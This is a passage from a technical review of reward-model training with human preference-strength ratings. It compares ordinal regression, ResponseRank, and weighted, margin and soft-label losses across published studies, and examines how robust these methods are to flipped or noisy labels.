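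The next table starts with the cat pair's gap of 2 and multiplies the gap and thresholds by the same factor. The last column is for a case where nine annotators call the superposition answer "better" and one calls it "worse".

| Scale | Loss of a "better" label | Loss of a "worse" label | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 3.79 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 7.05 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 17.50 | 1.83 |

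With one dissenting label in ten, the best scale is about 2. Dissent limits the scale only if the model can't fit the dissenting label. When every pair has one label, a large network can memorise a wrong one by reversing that pair's gap, and increasing the scale then lowers the loss again. That may be why the thresholds kept growing throughout the run when the researchers trained on HelpSteer3 without a penalty.

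To fix this, they add a penalty proportional to the sum of squared thresholds. Penalty weights from 0.1 to 5 worked, and the best value varied by model and dataset. At 0.1, the thresholds jumped suddenly between stable phases. Reward predictions were less reliable during the jumps, so the researchers excluded checkpoints saved then. A developer using the method doesn't have to choose a number for each strength level, but does have to tune the penalty weight and monitor the thresholds.

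Sensible-looking thresholds are poor evidence that the levels mean anything. If annotators chose among the seven levels at random, the unpenalised loss would be lowest when every response had the same score and the thresholds were 0.29, 0.92 and 1.79, because those values make all seven levels equally likely.

Afsharrad and colleagues also test an "all-threshold" loss, which has no probability model and adds up a penalty for every threshold on the wrong side of the gap. Confident errors have a larger effect under this loss. With the same thresholds, a wrong "slightly better" label on the cat pair pushes with a strength of 2.6, and a wrong "much better" label with a strength of 4.6. The formula as printed puts "slightly better" in the same range as a tie, so it is worth checking the numbering of the levels before implementing the loss.

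### One scale for everyone

All comparisons share one set of thresholds, regardless of annotator or prompt. Statisticians call this the proportional-odds constraint, and *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression* (2026) notes that it strongly restricts what a model can represent. Suppose one annotator chooses "much better" when the reward gap is at least 1, and another only when it is at least 3. The shared threshold might end up at 2. Training then widens the gaps for pairs the first annotator labelled and narrows them for pairs the second labelled, even though the two may agree on how good every response is.

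*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) studied how 1,394 people differed in scoring responses from 0 to 100. For each person, Raj fitted a line that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating, then pulled it towards the average line, more strongly if the person had given few or erratic ratings. The typical error in predicting held-out ratings was 23.3 points, compared with 25.5 when everyone shared one line. Most of that gain came from differences in people's baselines, and it appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores. A person's baseline cancels out when they compare two responses, so only the smaller part of the gain, from differences in how widely people spread their ratings, is relevant to strength ratings.

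One could give each annotator separate thresholds. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) describes, for human-computer interaction researchers, mixed models that extend ordinal regression to repeated ratings from the same people. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) fits thresholds to a single decision-maker, who shows the strength of a preference by the number of cards they place, and sets a minimum distance between thresholds so that no two can merge. Using either approach for reward models requires individual ratings. Thresholds learned from averaged labels, such as those in HelpSteer2-Preference, depend on the averaging procedure as well as the annotators.

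The scale may also vary between prompts. Khorasani and colleagues keep equally spaced margins of 1, 2 and 3 but divide the difference between gap and margin by a learned number between 0.5 and 2 that varies by prompt. A larger number makes the loss less sensitive to that prompt's labels. They predict the number from features of the prompt because the data can't determine it for each prompt separately. A single comparison fits any value equally well, and only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data had sets of comparisons that could determine it even in principle. A language model trained this way, with scores also adjusted for length, won 57.7% of 800 contests against one trained with a constant scale, as judged by a reward model. The spacing of the margins remains a guess. The researchers point out that they have evidence that strength predicts agreement, but that this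 doesn't establish equal spacing.

### Ranking comparisons within a group

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, does without a common scale. It works in five steps:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which strength is comparable, for example one group per annotator.
2. Write each comparison with the preferred response first, so that its gap should be positive.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest.
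4. Add an anchor at the bottom, an imaginary comparison whose gap is always zero.
5. Train the reward model to make these rankings likely.

The last step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The model fills a ranking from the top, and at each place the probability of picking a comparison is e^gap divided by the sum of e^gap over all comparisons not yet placed. The example in Kaufmann and colleagues uses four comparisons from one group, with response time as the measure of strength and made-up gaps.

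| Comparison | Response time | Gap | Chance of being picked next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 s | 1.7 | 5.47 / 13.30 = 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.7 s | 1.0 | 2.72 / 7.83 = 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.7 s | 0.9 | 2.46 / 5.11 = 0.48 |
| 4 | 2.3 s | 0.5 | 1.65 / 2.65 = 0.62 |
| Anchor | none | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the chances gives the ranking a probability of 0.043 and a loss of 3.15. A model that scored all responses equally would give each of the 120 possible orders a probability of 0.008 and a loss of 4.79.

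The anchor trains the model to predict which response won. Without it, subtracting 2 from every gap would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and the model could rank the strengths perfectly while getting all four preferences backwards. With a single comparison and the anchor, the probability is e^g / (e^g + 1) = σ(g), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons without a strength value can therefore go into the same training run as groups of one.

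Comparisons 2 and 3 took equally long, so their order in the table is arbitrary. In practice, the method puts tied comparisons in separate rankings, for instance one with 1 above 3 and another with 2 above 4. Each ranking must also fit into one training batch.

A wrong label still pushes the model strongly towards the mistake. Suppose the cat pair shares a ranking with one other comparison, whose gap is 1, and the annotator has wrongly preferred the entanglement answer. The push towards the mistake is 0.96 if the cat pair ranks first and 0.85 if it ranks second, compared with 0.88 under the plain loss. If the label is correct and the cat pair ranks second, the push is −0.55, which reduces the cat pair's gap because the model has to bring it below the other comparison's gap of 1.

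### Tests on synthetic data

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial items with 20 random attributes and a known true score. Each run had 50 training and 200 test comparisons, and they repeated every condition 100 times. In the first setting, choices and response times followed the true gaps without noise. In the second, choices followed the Bradley-Terry model and times varied at random. In the third, the drift-diffusion model generated both choices and times. About 8% of choices were wrong in the two noisy settings. The researchers then divided the comparisons among five simulated sources and multiplied each source's times by a random factor, as if some annotators were much slower than others.

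| Method | No noise | Random choices and times | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 77.7% | 76.9% | 76.3% |
| ResponseRank, ranked within each source | 82.1% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| ResponseRank, all sources pooled | 73.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, times shuffled | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Fixed formula from time to gap | 64.2% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

ResponseRank performed as well as the Bradley-Terry loss with 61 to 83% of the data. It also recovered the relative sizes of the true gaps better. The gain in accuracy was smallest under drift-diffusion, where response times indicated preference strength least reliably.

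When response times were shuffled as a control, so that they carried no information about preference strength, ResponseRank scored about nine points below the plain loss. The researchers call the method robust because this is still above chance, but a developer deciding whether to use strength data should compare the result with the plain loss, which ignores strength. Uninformative strengths did considerable harm by that comparison. Pooling the sources was also harmful. The researchers write that the pooled version scored slightly above the baseline, but in their figures it is four to six points below.

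The fixed formula did badly because it ignored differences in speed. Without those differences, it scored 83.2% and 81.8% in the first two settings, slightly ahead of ResponseRank, because the same formula had generated the data there. Correct numbers help, but people running annotation projects rarely know them. These tests also suit ranking in some respects, because every choice reflects one true score and the simulated times take many distinct values, whereas a verbal scale has only two or three levels.

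### What each loss assumes and what it loses

| Loss | What has to be true | What it learns | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, margins or soft labels | The chosen numbers suit the levels, and annotators use the levels alike | Scores only | Any difference between the chosen numbers and the real spacing |
| Ordinal regression | Annotators share one set of thresholds, and their errors are roughly logistic | Scores and the spacing of levels | Differences between annotators |
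| ResponseRank | Strengths are in roughly the right order within each group | Scores whose gaps follow that order | Ties, comparisons without a partner, and differences between groups |

Ordinal regression makes the fullest use of the labels. It treats a tie as evidence that the gap is small. This only works if the ties are still in the data, and Khorasani and colleagues note that an exact ordinal model has to represent either the ties or their removal. If a developer has filtered them out, the loss is lowest when the two inner thresholds meet at zero, which gives ties zero probability.

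ResponseRank doesn't use ties, although Kaufmann and colleagues suggest they could serve as evidence of small differences. It also can't rank two comparisons with the same strength against each other. If an annotator labels 80 preferences slight and 20 clear, at most 20 pairs can form, and the other 60 comparisons use the Bradley-Terry loss instead. Dividing comparisons into finer groups makes their strengths more comparable but leaves more of them without a partner.

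ResponseRank gets no strength information from an annotator who labels every preference "much better". This helps if the annotator is careless, since fixed weights would triple the influence of each of those labels. But it discards useful information if the annotator is a pharmacist who saw only prompts about drug interactions, where one answer in each pair was dangerous. Ranking within groups doesn't distinguish between these two annotators. It also treats the pharmacist's most serious case the same as another annotator's strongest preference about limericks, because both rank first in their groups.

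Before choosing between ordinal regression and ranking within annotators, a developer with individual ratings can check whether annotators share a scale. The developer trains an ordinary reward model, freezes its scores, and fits thresholds separately for several large groups of annotators on held-out comparisons. Thresholds account for the score gap in each comparison, so they separate rating habits from differences in the prompts people saw better than average strength does. If the thresholds roughly agree, ordinal regression can use every label. If one group's "much better" begins at the same score gap as another's "slightly better", ranking within annotators is safer, provided that most of them use more than one level.

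## What training on human strength data has shown

Few studies have compared reward models trained on the same comparisons with and without human strength ratings. In those that have, the ratings changed accuracy by 0 to 1.2 percentage points, and only one study repeated its training runs.

| Training data | How the loss used stated strength | Runs per method | Change from the plain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
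| Meta's helpfulness data for Llama 2 | Margins | No repeats reported | +0.4 to +0.5 on held-out labels |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Margins | No repeats reported | 0.0 on RewardBench |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Weights of 1, 2 and 3 | No repeats reported | +1.2 on RewardBench |
| MultiPref | Ranking within each annotator's work | 30 | +0.6 on RewardBench 2 |

### Margins and growing datasets

Meta's researchers trained Llama 2's helpfulness reward model with no margin, with small margins (up to 1) and with large margins (up to 3), then measured how often each version agreed with held-out labels.

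| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margins improved accuracy most where annotators had stated the strongest preferences, and slightly reduced it where they were unsure. Meta's researchers argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the language model, so the 1.6-point gain at the top level may matter more than the change in average accuracy, which rose by half a point at most. The test set held at most about 14,000 comparisons, so half a point is about 70 of them or fewer, and chance is hard to rule out without repeat runs.

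The margins explain very little of the fall in Llama 2's accuracy from strong to weak preferences. Accuracy drops by 24.6 points between the top and bottom preference levels without margins, and by 26.4 points with the large margins.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to the margin helping less as the dataset grew, but gives no figures. One plausible reason is that a reward model can learn more about preference strength from binary labels alone when it has more of them.

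The filtering may also have contributed, because Meta trained Llama 3's reward model only on comparisons in the top two levels. These would have had margins of 3 and 2 under the old scheme, so margins could have added little information about how they differed. For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it, producing a ranking of three responses. The edited response should beat the rejected one by more than the original choice does, so these rankings give some information about preference strength without anyone rating it.

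### Weights on a small, filtered dataset

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and weighted losses on HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for one pass through 6,766 comparisons. They then repeated the experiment starting from a model they had first trained to predict the separate helpfulness rating of each response.

| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
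|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness model | No further training | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
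| Helpfulness model | Weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The weighted loss scored highest from both starting points, beating the plain loss by 1.2 points from one and 1.0 from the other. When training began from the language model, accuracy rose on safety and on hard chat, where the benchmark pairs a good response with a great one, but fell by 1.9 points on reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider hard chat the category closest to their own data.

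The helpfulness model scored 93.0 without training on any comparisons, slightly more than the weighted loss achieved when training started from the language model. Annotators' separate ratings evidently contained much of the same information as comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of their preferences.

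The way the researchers chose which scores to report weakens the comparison between losses. In each run of about 53 steps, they saved a checkpoint every ten steps, tested four of these on RewardBench and reported the best result. They also tried three learning rates, so each reported score may be the best of as many as twelve. Every loss had the same number of attempts, so this selection doesn't obviously favour weighting, but it inflates all the scores and makes the ranking depend partly on chance. The limited number of test prompts alone gives each overall score a standard error of about 0.6 points.

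In another experiment, they removed 42 prompts that shared a seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt and retrained the best weighted model. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The removed prompts made up only 0.4% of the total and had little in common with the benchmark beyond phrases such as "I want you to act as a novelist", so much of the fall is probably ordinary variation between training runs.

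### How much single runs vary

Kaufmann and colleagues measured this variation by training each method 30 times on MultiPref, with a new split into training and test comparisons each time. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks comparisons by strength instead of weighting them, so the experiment tests whether stated strength is useful but does not test the weighted loss.

Ranking by the annotators' own "slight" and "clear" ratings raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over the plain loss. If the ratings made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.414). If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sample test, the result is compatible with anything from a 0.9-point drop to a 2.1-point gain.

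The same assumption implies that scores from repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of nearly 3 points. A developer who trained each method once would then see the worse method score higher about 44% of the time, even if ratings truly add 0.6 points. Scores for a 70-billion-parameter model on another benchmark may vary less. Still, this is a reason to treat the single-run gain of 1.2 points on HelpSteer2-Preference as promising but in need of repeating.

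Kaufmann and colleagues also trained on random rankings as a permuted-strength control. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, even random rankings beat the plain loss after three passes through the data, apparently because the ranking loss limits overfitting even when the rankings are random. On RewardBench 2, random rankings did not beat the plain loss, and rankings by stated strength did better than random ones. The strength ratings therefore contain information, but this experiment could not show that it was enough to beat the plain loss.

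The length of training also affects the comparison. The plain loss did better on MultiPref after two passes and on RewardBench 2 after three. Most of the extra gain on RewardBench 2 came from a category that tests whether a response sticks to the prompt. If a study fixed the number of passes without checking, its conclusion about whether strength ratings help could depend on which test it used.

Agreement among the four annotators was a much better strength signal than any one annotator's rating, and response times performed poorly. Weighting by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points, too large a gain to attribute to chance. It also matched the plain loss's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons, but each comparison needed four labels, so it used about 2.8 times as many labels. A developer who already has four labels per comparison could use them this way, but the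 result doesn't justify buying them.

### Weights, margins and soft labels against one another

Afsharrad and colleagues tested more combinations of model and dataset than anyone else, though with a single random seed. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and compared their ordinal regression with the three fixed-number losses. The table averages their results over the six combinations.

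| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weighted | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Weights scored higher than margins in five of the six pairs on RewardBench, but in only two of six on RM-Bench. Which method did better also depended on the model. With HelpSteer2 as training data, margins scored 4.5 points higher than weights on RewardBench for the Llama model, but 5.1 points lower for the Mistral model.

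Much of this looks like noise. The Mistral and Zephyr models are both fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, so training on each is close to repeating a run. Yet on HelpSteer2, soft labels had the lowest RewardBench average of the six methods with Mistral (69.4%) and the highest with Zephyr (80.7%). The paper also gives two sets of RM-Bench results for the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 with symmetric ordinal regression. The totals are close (65.1% and 65.4%), but accuracy on the hard setting is 48.7% in one and 41.8% in the other. This difference may come from training length, since one experiment used eight passes through the data and the other used five.

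Ordinal regression had the highest average on both benchmarks, and the symmetric version came first in seven of the twelve tests. It may have benefited from having an extra setting to tune, the penalty weight, and from learning from near-ties. The HelpSteer2 training set contained 8,677 comparisons, about 1,900 more than Wang and colleagues used, and the additional ones are probably those whose average rating rounds to zero. A weighted loss that multiplies by the rating gives these comparisons no weight.

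The main results omit the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they can't show whether any of these methods beats ignoring strength. Afsharrad and colleagues compare against the plain loss only in a separate error analysis, using the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. There, the model trained with the plain loss ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, and the one trained with ordinal regression ranked 282 wrongly, 35% fewer.

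These counts don't fit the main results. If 282 of 2,985 pairs were wrong, 90.6% were right, but the same set-up averages 84.3% in the main results. Some difference is possible because RewardBench's overall score gives equal weight to four categories of different sizes (358 chat prompts, 456 hard chat prompts, 740 safety prompts and 1,431 reasoning prompts). But given these sizes and the accuracy in each category, the smallest number of errors consistent with the main results is nearly 400. That minimum assumes every reasoning error fell on the 447 maths prompts, which each count for more than a coding prompt.

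By the same calculation, the margin loss made at least 520 errors and the weighted loss at least 650. If the error analysis and the main results came from comparable runs, the plain loss, with 433 errors, would have beaten both. The error analysis probably used different checkpoints, though the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. Until someone does, the 35% reduction is weak evidence that ordinal regression beats the plain loss, and the counts are not reliable evidence about weights or margins.

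Afsharrad and colleagues also found that ordinal regression made smaller mistakes. On wrongly ranked pairs, the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 under the plain loss. Part of this difference comes from the scale of the scores, because the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores within a few points of zero and the plain loss has no such penalty. Dividing all the plain model's scores by eight would reduce its average gap on wrongly ranked pairs to about 0.5 without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would first divide each model's gaps by its typical gap on correctly ranked pairs.

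A final test measured how well each model could predict the strength rating. Ordinal regression predicted the exact level for 29.7% of 448 held-out comparisons and came within one level for 72.5%. For the other three losses, the researchers froze the trained model and then fitted thresholds. The best of these predicted the exact level for 16.1% and came within one level for 48.7%.

That is worse than always answering "tie". In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 22% of average ratings are ties and another 33% are slight preferences, so that rule would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The fitted thresholds probably failed because the researchers fitted them to comparisons the models had already trained on, where the reward gaps were unusually large. The experiment shows that ordinal regression learns something about strength, but the other losses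 may have done so too, because thresholds fitted on fresh comparisons might have done much better.

### Results for the finished language model

A one-point gain in a reward model's benchmark accuracy may not improve the language model, which is what developers ultimately care about. Wang and colleagues tested the language model itself by adapting direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model, to the plain, margin and weighted losses.

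They then scored the resulting models on three automated tests, each judged by a version of GPT-4. MT-Bench gives a mark out of 10 for answers to 80 two-part questions. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, corrected for answer length, and Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult user requests.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
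|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain loss | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin loss | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Weighted loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The differences between the three versions are too small to support Wang and colleagues' view that the weighted version is the best and is evidence that preference strength is worth modelling. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points, and the Arena-Hard scores are uncertain by nearly 3 points either way. All three versions also scored lower on Arena-Hard than the model they started from.

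The study trained language models against its best weighted reward model using two reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO reached 58.6 on Arena-Hard and REINFORCE reached 85.0, so the choice of algorithm made a difference of 26 points. The study did not train a language model against the plain-loss reward model, so its results can't show how much the weights improved these scores, if at all.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reports a clearer benefit from willingness to pay. Its method trains the language model so that the difference in implied reward between two responses matches the amount the annotator would pay, using squared error instead of a logistic loss. These models outperformed those trained on plain choices on benchmarks including Arena-Hard. The paper's explanation is that payments let training concentrate on the improvements that matter most. In an ordinary run on plain choices,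 the loss rose for 27 of 100 held-out comparisons even as the average fell, so training does improve some prompts at the expense of others.

This comparison changes both the data and the loss, so it needs the same control with shuffled payments as the paper's test on held-out payments. With only five annotators, it is also unclear how well the result would hold for a larger group.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on four simulated control tasks, three with robots and one with highway traffic. Policies trained with it generally performed better, but with five runs for each set-up, the differences were often within the margin of error. The preference strengths came from the simulation's true rewards, so they were less noisy than any human rating.

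### Why the studies disagree

Chance could explain most of the disagreement between the studies. If single runs vary by 2 or 3 points, a gain of 1.2 points in one study, no gain in another and a reversed order in a third are all compatible with a small real benefit. The studies also differ in ways that should affect how much strength ratings help.

The most suggestive difference between the studies is how many people's judgments went into each strength value. In MultiPref, one person's choice between "slight" and "clear" added 0.6 points. HelpSteer2-Preference averaged the three closest ratings on a finer scale, and weighting by strength added 1.2 points. Agreement among four people added 3.0 points in MultiPref. One would expect this order if noise in the ratings were the main obstacle, although the studies used different losses, models and benchmarks. If noise is the explanation, a developer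 with one rating per comparison should expect a smaller gain than the 1.2 points in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Filtering the data has an effect similar to weighting and may matter as much. When Wang and colleagues put back the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most, the score of their best weighted model fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the annotations instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3. They didn't repeat this with the plain loss, so it's unclear whether weights help more on clean data, where the strength values are more accurate, or on noisy data, where there are more errors to suppress.

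Dataset size is a weaker explanation. Meta saw the benefit of margins shrink as its data grew, and the clearest gain from weights came with a dataset of fewer than 7,000 comparisons. But MultiPref is also small, with 5,323 prompts, and stated strength had little effect there. Size probably matters because it affects how much the reward model can learn from binary labels alone, which also depends on how varied the prompts are and how much the language model had already learned.

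The two studies also differed in tuning. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss and found that more than one pass through the data led to overfitting. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes and settled on one learning rate for the reward model. They kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which limits the damage from overfitting, but a shared learning rate can still favour one loss over another. The differences between methods are so small that any of these choices could change which method ranks first.

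### What developers use

Lambert notes that most developers train reward models with the plain loss, and Afsharrad and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current methods largely ignore preference strength even when datasets record it. A common compromise, used for Llama 3, is to have annotators rate strength but use the ratings only to decide which comparisons to keep.

Some developers discard much more information about preference strength. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset, GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts on a ten-point scale for several qualities. Wang and colleagues describe a widely cited conversion that labels the response with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Training then treats a pair scored 9 and 2 the same as a pair scored 9 and 8.

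Other developers do include preference strength in the loss. Apple's researchers used soft labels, and the Nvidia team that introduced the weighted loss used it again for HelpSteer3-Preference. This reuse shows that the team found the loss practical, but it isn't independent evidence that weights help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, presents a margin as a common extension of the plain loss. However, the margin in its formula is the same for every comparison, so it enforces a wider gap between scores without reflecting preference strength.

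Preference strength estimated by a model is more common in methods that train the language model directly. Lambert lists several, including REBEL, that use the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses to decide how far apart training should push them. This needs no extra annotation and works on any dataset. But if the reward model learned only from binary labels, its scores add no information about how strongly people feel, and they pass on the model's biases.

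## Testing robustness by adding known errors

A reward model can score higher on a benchmark without becoming less sensitive to wrong labels. For example, strength ratings might help it learn more from the correct labels, or a new loss might limit overfitting, as random rankings did on MultiPref. To test whether errors do less damage, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, and the simplest way is to add the errors themselves. They train a reward model, reverse a chosen set of labels, train again with everything else unchanged, and compare the two models on held-out comparisons with trusted labels.

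Suppose one loss reaches 80% accuracy on the original labels and 72% after the flips, while another goes from 78% to 75%. The first scores higher in an ordinary benchmark comparison, but the second is more robust and would be the better choice for a project whose labels are as noisy as the altered set.

Human labels already contain errors, and flipping a wrong label corrects it. If a share e of the labels is wrong and researchers flip a random share p, the share of wrong labels becomes e + p − 2ep. For example, if 20% of the labels are wrong and researchers flip 30% at random, 38% end up wrong, not 50%.

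### Why rankings survive many flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped random labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They report that performance was unaffected until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels.

"Unaffected" overstates the models' robustness. With 30% of labels flipped, they kept 92 to 95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback and on votes from Chatbot Arena, but only 79 to 93% on HH. If a reward model's best accuracy is 65%, random guessing achieves 77% of that, so a model that keeps 79% is barely better than chance.

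Still, most of the models held up well, and the Bradley-Terry model explains why. If a share q of people prefer response A and researchers flip a share p of the labels, the share of labels favouring A becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2p)(q − 0.5)

This stays above one half as long as p is below one half, so flips shrink every gap but don't change which response should win. The last column of the table uses the same rough voting measure as before, in which a wrong label cancels a right one.

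| Share flipped | Gap if 95% prefer A | Gap if 60% prefer A | Comparisons needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.94 | 0.41 | 1× |
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.32 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.24 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.16 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.08 | 25× |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

A dataset with many comparisons on similar questions can lose most of its information before the rankings get worse. The number of comparisons needed quadruples as the error rate rises from 30% to 40%, which is about the range where accuracy dropped in the experiments.

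Shen and colleagues observed this shrinking as they flipped more labels. The models' predicted probabilities on RewardBench clustered around 0.5, and this happened at lower flip rates for models trained on HH and Chatbot Arena. They suggest that HH's labels may have had more errors to begin with.

Noise improved one common measure of quality, expected calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. This error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when the researchers flipped 30% of UltraFeedback's labels. The model had been overconfident, and the flips made it less confident. A model that always predicts 0.5 can have a calibration error of zero, so good calibration is not evidence of robustness.

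### Why language models seem more fragile

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) report a more alarming result in the abstract of *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, where they say that a ten-percentage-point increase in noise can lower a language model's win rate by 30 points.

The researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of responses to summarisation and dialogue prompts, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers corrupted the labels. They then trained the smaller model with direct preference optimisation and measured how often its new responses scored higher on the reward model than those from before training. They repeated each experiment five to ten times.

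The 30-point loss occurs only at the highest noise levels. Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowers the win rate by less than 10 points when noise is below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it is above 40%. Training still improved the language model at 45% noise and made it worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Both studies found a shallow decline followed by a steep one. The steep decline also begins at a similar level of noise in both, counting the errors already in the human datasets. If 20% of labels are wrong at the start, flipping 30 to 40% of the labels leaves 38 to 44% wrong.

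The remaining difference probably comes from what each study measured. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so shrinking gaps don't affect it until some of them change sign. Direct preference optimisation also uses the size of the gap, and a smaller gap moves the language model less far from where it started. With 40% of otherwise perfect labels flipped, the gap settles at about 0.4, and the model barely changes. Reinforcement learning against a reward model has the same weakness if it penalises drift from the starting model. The shrunken rewards no longer outweigh the penalty, so accuracy alone can make the reward model look better than it is.

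Gao and colleagues also tested whether removing uncertain comparisons helps, which is the closest their study comes to weighting by preference strength. They used one kind of noise that flipped labels uniformly at random and two that made errors more likely when the responses had similar scores. All three did about equal harm at the same overall error rate, but dropping comparisons with small score gaps helped only when the errors were concentrated in close pairs. In that case, a filter that removed more than half the data improved results at every noise level. The filter had no effect against uniform flips because the error rate among the remaining comparisons was unchanged.

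This is a favourable test for preference strength because the filter used the same scores that had determined where the errors fell. Human ratings such as "much better" are far less precise than these scores. Two standard ways to reduce overfitting, more dropout and a stronger penalty for drift, did not help and sometimes made results worse.

### Errors in the strength rating

On a scale with several levels, a label can have the wrong strength and still favour the right response. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their symmetric ordinal regression by training a Llama model on HelpSteer2 with errors added to the labels. They moved labels one level up or down at random in one set of runs, and replaced them with a random choice from all seven levels in the other.

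| Share of labels changed | Shifted: RewardBench | Shifted: RM-Bench | Random: RewardBench | Random: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label by one level did no visible harm. A shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. Each label was also equally likely to move up or down, so most of the errors cancelled out. The researchers call this noise systematic and credit the learned thresholds with absorbing it, but the experiment doesn't test a systematic error, such as an annotator always overstating preferences by one level.

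Replacing labels at random did more damage, though less than the percentage replaced might suggest. Three of the seven levels favour the right response, three favour the wrong one, and one is a tie, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about 21% of them. This loses as much information as flipping a quarter of all labels. The paper states that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points.

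Each score appears to come from a single run, and some of the variation can't be due to noise in the labels, because the reasoning score on RewardBench was higher with three quarters of the labels replaced (72.4%) than with half replaced (61.9%). The researchers also didn't train models with any other loss on the same corrupted labels. The results therefore show that ordinal regression tolerates some noise, but not that it tolerates more than the plain loss or a weighted one.

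### Finding errors without strength ratings

Alternative methods look for wrong labels in data without strength ratings by comparing each label with what a model has learned from the rest.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and averaged their reward gaps. About a quarter of the comparisons in HH had a negative average gap, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one of these comparisons, the prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of useful advice, and the average gap was −5.86.

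To check this inferred strength, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel held-out comparisons. Its labels matched 96% of the original ones in the group of 500 with the largest gaps, 54% in the group with gaps near zero, and 16% in the group with the most negative gaps. The researchers then tried several remedies, including flipping the 10% of labels with the lowest gaps and using σ(average gap) as a soft label. The soft label is 0.003 for the study advice, which almost completely reverses the original label, and 0.5 for a pair with an average gap of zero.

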